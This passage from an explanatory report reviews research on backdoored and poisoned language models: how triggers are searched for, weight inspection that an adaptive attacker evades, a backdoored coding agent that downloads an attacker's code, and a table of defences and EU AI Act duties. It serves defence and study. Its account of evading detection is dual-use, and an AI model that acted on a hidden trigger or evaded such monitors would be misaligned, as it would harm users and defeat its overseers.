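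The researchers had put the trigger on the list of strings to test, so this result shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. Trying all 128,000 tokens of a typical vocabulary would require about 19 million answers from the model, which is feasible, but trying every string of three tokens is not. Three search methods that build a string step by step never recovered the trigger and instead found strings that make a model misbehave in general.

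Ranking first also meant little in some cases. On one model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the label just as the trigger did. The paper's abstract overstates the result by claiming that trying tokens recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

Two of the study's other findings are more encouraging for defenders. A backdoor that responded to references to Joe Biden also responded to references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so a tester could find it without guessing the right president. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points in some poisoned models, although other capability scores barely changed. But the researchers measured this shift against a matching clean model, which the defender they describe doesn't have.

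Another method examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted the training to evade the method, it failed in all 16 cases. This evasion requires control over how the model trains, which someone who plants text on the web doesn't have. The failures may therefore matter less for poisoned pretraining data than for altered models that people download. But the successes come from fine-tuned models, so they may not carry over to pretraining.

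Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the planted behaviour, tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal values. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than filtering, because their attack must end in a command, whatever the trigger. They recommend several checks but did not test them. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, and give it only the permissions it needs. The developer can also allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones.

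A list of approved addresses would probably have stopped the planted command, which always fetched code from the same address. The list would work even if nobody knew about the backdoor. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the attacker can change the code at that address at any time. But the address is fixed in the model, so once one victim discovers it, everyone else can block it.

Asking users to approve commands is a weaker defence. The prompts with the natural trigger were setup requests, so the malicious command would not look unusual to the user. The 4B agent produced the command in about half of single attempts. If 1,000 users each sent one prompt with the trigger and 90% of those shown the command rejected it, about 50 would still run it. A sandbox without internet access would prevent the download, but it would also block many genuine setup tasks.

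A developer can also monitor the model's internal activations for signs that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors distinguished triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even when built without using the trigger. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so an outsider's backdoor might look different.

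Limits on the commands a model can run would not help against false medical claims, because a chatbot can give harmful advice without running anything. The table compares the main experiments with the defences. "Argued" means that someone has made a case about whether the defence would work but has not tested it on that attack.

| Experiment | Data checks | Further clean training | Search for a trigger | Checks in use |
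|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gibberish documents (Souly and colleagues) | Argued | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Poisoned chats (Zhang and colleagues) | Tested: rewriting removed gibberish but kept most false claims | Tested: three of four attacks survived | Unknown | Unknown |
| Company bias (Graf and colleagues) | Tested: 5.5% of pages with planted text passed | Tested: removed most of the bias | Argued: no trigger to find | Unknown |
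| Agent's command (Hu and colleagues) | Argued | Tested: backdoor survived | Unknown | Argued |
| Vaccine misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | Argued | Tested: no significant improvement | Argued: no trigger to find | Tested: caught 92%, with many false alarms |
| Secret response (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Tested: classifier rated every sample low | Tested: no effect | Unknown | Unknown |

### What the law requires and what companies publish

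Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

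Article 15 could therefore apply to a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but it would not normally apply to a coding agent or to a general chatbot that a parent asks about vaccines. The duty falls on the company that supplies the high-risk system, which may have built it on another company's model and be unable to inspect the training data. The article does not set a minimum recall for filters or prescribe a test for backdoors, so its practical effect will depend heavily on technical standards.

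The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy also describes known countermeasures, but it is voluntary guidance.

Outsiders can judge a company's precautions only by what it publishes. Microsoft says it offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for AI models. The scans look for malicious code hidden in a model's files, which Microsoft treats as a separate problem from a backdoor in the weights. A model could pass the scan even if it had learned to run an attacker's command.

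Publishing the filters' measured recall would be more informative. A developer could add harmless test documents to its raw web pages and count how many got through the filters. Other people could then use the published result to estimate how many documents an attacker would need, without learning how the filters work. The test would extend Zhang and colleagues' proposal to plant harmless backdoors in large training runs.
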